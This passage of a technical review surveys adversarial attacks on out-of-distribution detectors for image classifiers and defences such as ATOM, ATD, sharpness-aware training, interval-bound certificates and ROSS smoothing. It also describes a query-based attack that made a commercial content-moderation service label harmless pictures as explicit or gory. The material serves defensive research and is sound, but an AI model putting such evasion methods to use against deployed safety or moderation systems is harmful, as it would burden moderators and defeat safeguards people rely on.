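The strongest reply to Li and colleagues comes from work on large pretrained networks. If a classifier misses foreign objects because it has learned too few features, one pretrained on a large, varied collection should miss fewer. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan found such a gain in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They tested with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, a hard test on which ODIN had made almost no difference, and raised the AUROC from 85% to more than 96%. They used vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of roughly 21,000 classes from which the 1,000-class ImageNet is drawn.

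Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and their own measurements support this. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of confidence was 83.2% for a ResNet-18 and 56.2% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on images from the internet. On textures, the figures were 71.0% and 48.0%. Among 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually also better at detecting unfamiliar images.

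Progress on the hardest images was slow. Even with the large transformer's activations, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%, and the best practical detector consistently scored lower than the oracle. A larger network learns more of the features a detector needs, but the detector still has to identify which of them matter.

Some of the benefit also comes from having seen the supposedly unfamiliar objects before. Li and colleagues found a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD among networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. The same may be true of the CIFAR result, since ImageNet-21K contains many photographs of dogs, trucks and ships. Such a network can distinguish a dog from the CIFAR-100 classes because it learned during pretraining what dogs look like. This is useful for a system that will mostly encounter common objects, and it makes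 the network shown only airplanes, cats and trucks a poor guide to current practice. There is less reason to expect the same benefit for objects that are also rare in the pretraining images or missing from them.

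## 2019 to 2026: out-of-distribution detectors under attack

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes its score from a neural network, so an attacker can follow the gradient of that score as easily as the gradient of a classifier's loss. Raising the score $S$ of an unfamiliar image gets it accepted, and lowering the score of a familiar image gets it flagged:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le ε} S(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}+\delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le ε} S(x_{\text{familiar}}+\delta)$$

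If an attacker fools the out-of-distribution detector in a car that reads road signs, the car might mistake an altered advertisement for a speed limit sign or reject its reading of an ordinary stop sign.

### Perturbed unfamiliar images

In 2019 Sehwag and colleagues tried to get unfamiliar images past two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, which is trained to give all classes equal probability on synthetic images near the edge of the familiar data. For each unfamiliar image, they picked a CIFAR-10 class at random and used 100 steps of PGD to perturb the image so that the classifier would predict that class. They did not attack the detectors' scores separately, because both detectors score confidently labelled images as more familiar. The table gives each detector's FPR95 on the perturbed images.

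| Unfamiliar images | ODIN, limit 8/255 | ODIN, limit 16/255 | Calibrated, limit 8/255 | Calibrated, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 (everyday objects) | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

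Without perturbations, ODIN had flagged more than 78% of the images in every collection. These figures come from a DenseNet. ODIN's success with perturbed noise depended on the network, and on a Wide ResNet it missed almost all such images.

The evidence that the calibrated classifier is more robust is weak. Its acceptance rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with a photograph of a cat, which the detector would normally accept. The search must therefore have missed perturbations that work, and Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the network's gradients were not informative enough to guide it.

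Adversarial training on familiar images protected much less well against attacks on unfamiliar ones. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Mądry et al.'s method, the attack produced the chosen label for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet images, 54.9% of VOC12 images and 87.9% of noise images. Handwritten digits were an exception, at 5.1%. On a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee, the attack succeeded for 0.6% of digits but 72.1% of ImageNet images. The guarantee covers only images close to digits, so this result doesn't contradict it.

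Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, using only the probabilities it returned. They started with 30 pictures of digits, clothes and noise, all labelled "safe" by the service. After an average of 3,000 queries, they could make the service place every picture in each of its four objectionable categories, such as "explicit" or "gore", with an average confidence of 70%. An attacker could use such pictures to swamp human moderators with harmless material.

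Sehwag and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every image, as did the later detector studies discussed here. Their results don't show whether a single universal perturbation could get most unfamiliar images accepted. This seems plausible, because Zhang and colleagues had computed universal perturbations from photographs unrelated to the target network's classes. But those experiments measured only labels, and for the attack to work, a detector would also have to give the altered images a high score.

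### Training on perturbed outliers

One defence is to train the network on perturbed versions of unfamiliar images (outliers). Sehwag and colleagues added a class for outliers and used adversarial training on both familiar and unfamiliar images. With 5,000 ImageNet pictures as outliers, the attack's success rate on other ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 outliers instead lowered the ImageNet success rate to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to a different collection. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1% with one collection of outliers and 3.1% with four.

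Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, also used an extra class, but they perturbed only the outliers and chose them more carefully. With $K$ known classes, their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(x,\,y)\right] + λ\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le ε} L(u+\delta,\,K+1)\right]$$

Here $u$ is an outlier and $K+1$ is the extra class. The first term is the ordinary loss on familiar images. The second is low only if the network still classifies $u$ as an outlier after the worst perturbation that PGD can find. The detector's score is the probability of the extra class, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar input.

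The network learns little from most outliers because they are too easy to detect. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and an attacker can move an input by 0.5. The network will detect an outlier at 10 whether it places the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs at 1.2 or at 5. An outlier at 2 is more useful because the attacker can move it to 1.5, so the network will detect it under attack only if the boundary is below 1.5.

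ATOM therefore looks for difficult outliers before each pass through the data. For CIFAR-10, it draws 400,000 pictures from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection and sorts them by the outlier score the current network gives them. It skips the 50,000 with the lowest scores, since some may show CIFAR-10 classes such as cats or trucks, and trains on the next 100,000.

The next table gives results for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. The attack had a limit of 8/255 and targeted each detector's own score. ACET, which originally trained on perturbed noise, used Tiny Images here.

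| Method | FPR95, unaltered | AUROC, unaltered | FPR95, attacked | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 50.5% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 13.8% |
| ODIN | 21.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.0% | 90.3% | 95.1% | 12.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 97.7% | 74.5% | 78.1% |
| ATOM with random outliers | 2.7% | 99.1% | 44.3% | 68.6% |
| ATOM without perturbations | 1.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
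| ATOM | 1.7% | 99.2% | 20.6% | 88.9% |

Outlier exposure works very well on unaltered images but fails under attack. Removing either the perturbations or the choice of outliers made ATOM much less robust.

The results behind ATOM's average vary widely. Among attacked images from the LSUN scene collection, it accepted 0.4% of the cropped ones but 52.8% of the shrunken ones. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random starts, lowered its AUROC from 88.9% to 83.8%, and a still stronger one might lower it further.

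Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no gradients. They made 75 versions of each unfamiliar image, using common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog at several strengths, and kept the one that the detector scored as most familiar. On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted 25.3% of these images and outlier exposure accepted 56.3%. On CIFAR-100, ATOM accepted 93.2%, compared with 38.7% under the 8/255 attack. Resistance to small perturbations therefore did not extend to the kinds of change that weather or a poor camera could cause, at least when an attacker could choose among them.

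ATOM's main drawback is the computation needed for training, which took 21 hours, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary network and 5 for outlier exposure. It did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 95.2%, compared with 94.4% for the ordinary network.

Chen and colleagues also tested the defence proposed by Sehwag and colleagues, with 5,000 outliers from Tiny Images, and the defence accepted almost 100% of attacked images. In Sehwag and colleagues' 2019 test, an attack had to produce one particular CIFAR-10 class to succeed, whereas Chen and colleagues only required it to avoid the extra class. The second goal is easier for the attacker and more relevant to a detector, which is meant to flag the image whatever its label would be. The outliers also came from a different source than the test images, which made the task harder for the defence.

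### Attacks in both directions

ATOM leaves familiar images unperturbed in training, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could get such images flagged as outliers. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method Is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2022) attacked both familiar images and outliers and found that detection became much less accurate. Their defence, ATD, trains a network called a discriminator to separate familiar images from outliers, using perturbed examples of both.

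ATD and ATOM both need a collection of outliers. Li and colleagues, who argued that detectors should accept attacked familiar images, proposed a sharpness-aware defence that doesn't need one. Their network maps images onto two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, and learns to place images of the same class close together. The detector flags an image that lies far from its nearest neighbours among the training images.

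They combine adversarial training on familiar images with a method for making training more stable. Perturbed images can make the loss change sharply when the weights change, so that training struggles to settle. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights $θ$ whose surroundings also have a low loss. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_θ \; \max_{\|w\| \le ρ} L(θ+w)$$

This resembles adversarial training, with the perturbation $w$ applied to the weights instead of the pixels. At each update, the method moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to adjust the original weights.

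Li and colleagues compared the three defences on unaltered images and under five attacks, each limited to changes of 8/255 on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images. The average columns cover the unaltered images and all five attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
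| ATOM | 88.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| ATD | 94.2% | 79.6% | 87.4% | 77.4% |
| Sharpness-aware | 95.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 87.6% |

ATOM's 88.2% on unaltered images is far below the 99.2% that Chen and colleagues reported. This may be largely because Li and colleagues used photographs of food as outliers, which cover a much narrower range of objects than Tiny Images.

The sharpness-aware defence's apparent robustness also needs a stronger test. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 88.1% under PGD, higher than the 87.3% on unaltered images. A successful attack on the detector would not raise its AUROC, since the attacker could always leave the images unaltered. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for fooling classifiers and apparently did not target the distance that this detector uses. AutoAttack, which is stronger but also designed for classifiers, lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only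 to 93.0%.

### Guarantees from interval bounds

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, sought a proven limit on the classifier's confidence for all permitted perturbations of an unfamiliar image. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees covered only noise images and their perturbations, while the new ones also covered images from other classification tasks.

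The method follows intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an image has two colour values, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. They then lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.3 and 0.5. Let the network have two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The value of $h_1$ lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. In the same way, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.1. If there are two classes and one leads the other by $h_1 + h_2$, the lead is at most 1.0, so confidence cannot exceed 73.1%, whichever perturbation the attacker picks.

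The true maximum in this example is 71.1%. The bound is higher because $h_1$ peaks when $x_2$ is 0.3 and $h_2$ peaks when it is 0.5, and $x_2$ cannot be both. Interval bounds don't account for such conflicts, and the error tends to grow with each layer. In a deep network with ordinary training, the bound can easily be too close to 100% to be useful.

Training must therefore lower the upper bound on confidence for outliers, not just the confidence that an attack finds. This restricts the same weights that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, so strengthening the guarantee tends to reduce accuracy.

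Meinke and colleagues later put the guarantee in a separate discriminator, which estimates the probability $p(\text{in}|x)$ that an image is familiar. They combine this with an ordinary classifier:

$$p(y|x) = p(y|x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}|x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}|x)\big)$$

If the image is familiar, the classifier's probabilities apply. If not, each of the $K$ classes gets an equal share.

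Suppose there are ten classes, and interval bounds prove that $p(\text{in}|x)$ is at most 0.2 for every permitted perturbation of a picture of a mushroom. Even if an attacker makes the classifier 100% certain of "cat", the final confidence is at most 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. If the proven limit were 0.95, the final confidence could reach 0.955, and the guarantee would be of little use. The strength of the guarantee depends on how well the discriminator recognises each image as unfamiliar.

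The combination does not change the classifier's labels, because it multiplies every class probability by the same number and then adds the same amount to each, which preserves their order. But it can lower the confidence in a correct label. If the discriminator wrongly gives a real cat a probability of 0.2 of being in-distribution, a 99% confidence in "cat" falls to 27.8%, and the detector will probably flag the image. Tramèr's reduction does not rule out strong guarantees of this kind, because it concerns perturbations of familiar images.

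### Smoothing an existing score

Users of an already trained network may not be able to retrain it. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica and colleagues propose a method called ROSS, which makes an existing detector's score harder to manipulate:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a colour scale from 0 to 1.
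2. Compute the original score for every copy.
3. Find the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $s$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$.
4. Combine them into a new score.

The new score is

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95},\, m) + \max(0,\, m-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{λ}{s}\right)$$

$S_{95}$ is the level that the medians of 95% of familiar images exceed, and λ is usually 0.05. The last term gives a bonus to images whose scores vary little under noise, because Stoica and colleagues expect scores to vary more for unfamiliar images.

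Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.6 and two images have the same median, 0.9. If their deviations are 0.02 and 0.1, their final scores are 0.6 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.65 and 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.05. An image with a median of 0.4, which is below $S_{95}$, keeps that score however small its deviation. Otherwise, an unfamiliar image with a low but very steady score would get a large bonus.

The bonus can reorder only the images that score above $S_{95}$, so with a threshold at exactly $S_{95}$, ROSS accepts the same images as the median alone. Stoica and colleagues report that, for a base score called GEN, the bonus lowered the FPR95 on unaltered images from 53.8% to 45.8%, so they probably used a different threshold.

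The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 when an attacker lowers the scores of familiar images or raises those of unfamiliar ones. PRO is the detector that lowers the classifier's confidence in an image before scoring it, and fDBD bases its score on an image's estimated distance from the decision boundaries.

| Detector | Lowered, 2/255 | Raised, 2/255 | Lowered, 8/255 | Raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
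| Confidence | 68.4% | 57.8% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| ODIN | 69.1% | 52.6% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| PRO with GEN | 81.8% | 73.0% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| ROSS with confidence | 77.7% | 77.7% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 81.0% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

PRO is much more robust to attacks that lower scores than to attacks that raise them. ROSS performs about equally well against both, because random noise favours neither direction.

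ROSS clearly improves on confidence at a perturbation size of 2/255. At 8/255, when an attacker targets unfamiliar images, it raises the AUROC from 3.76% to 52.65%, which is still close to chance. Its FPR95 is 89.8%.

These attacks targeted the original score rather than ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the random noise, with a limit of 4/255 and five noisy copies, and found it weaker than the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so the strongest attack available to them cannot be weaker than that. The result suggests that the noise-aware attack they tried was not the best available.

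Median smoothing can also provide a guarantee, but only against much smaller perturbations. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a perturbation of ℓ2 length $r$ can raise the median at most to the percentile

$$Φ\left(\frac{r}{σ}\right)$$

of the scores that noise produced around the original image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.1 can raise it to the 84th percentile. A CIFAR image perturbed by 8/255 in every value has moved by 1.74, or more than 17 standard deviations, so the limit is practically the 100th percentile and guarantees nothing.

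Stronger noise makes ROSS more robust up to a point, but it also hides the details that separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The table shows AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score.

| Noise | Unaltered | Lowered, 8/255 | Raised, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

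Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1, which lowers performance on unaltered images by about six points compared with the weakest noise. Running time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, because a graphics processor can score all 25 copies together.

### Does robustness help with ordinary unfamiliar images?

A detector can be robust and still perform poorly. One that gives every image a score of 0.7 is immune to perturbations, but its AUROC is 50%. ROSS comes close to this with a noise level of 0.25, where its AUROC is already so low that attacks change it by at most about eight points.

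Defences that change how the network is trained could in principle do better, by teaching it features that are stable and useful for detection. The next table compares AUROCs on unaltered unfamiliar images with and without adversarial training. The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues, who perturbed outliers. The others come from Li and colleagues, who perturbed familiar images. Jitter is the attack that the sharpness-aware defence normally uses in training.

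| Familiar images and method | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATOM's choice of outliers | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM's choice of outliers | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10, sphere only, Jitter | 88.4% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, both spaces, Jitter | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, both spaces, sharpness-aware, Jitter | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, both spaces, sharpness-aware, PGD | 96.0% | 60.3% |

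With ATOM, adversarial training greatly improved robustness but made almost no difference to ordinary detection. It improved ordinary detection by nearly six points with the sphere alone, but lowered it by about one point with both spaces. Sharpness-aware minimisation recovered most of that point. Replacing Jitter with PGD made the detector little better than chance, even on unattacked images. Such a large drop may reflect a bad training run rather than a general harm from PGD training.

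Adversarial training may make unfamiliar images harder to detect, because it seems to narrow the gap in confidence that some detectors rely on. Sehwag and colleagues reported that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 93% on familiar images and about 75% on three collections of unfamiliar photographs. For ordinary classifiers, they reported 99% and 53%. The comparison is rough, because the unfamiliar images may not have been the same and averages do not show how much the scores overlap.

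The effect of training on ordinary detection ranged from a gain of six points to a loss of 36, so the steady trade-off with robustness seen in the smoothing results does not appear to be a general rule. One reason may be that a change in training can hurt one score and help another. In the 2026 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, no detector was best for every way of training one ImageNet network. Each row of the table uses a single score, so even the fall to 60.3% might be smaller with a detector that did not depend on distances to the nearest training images.
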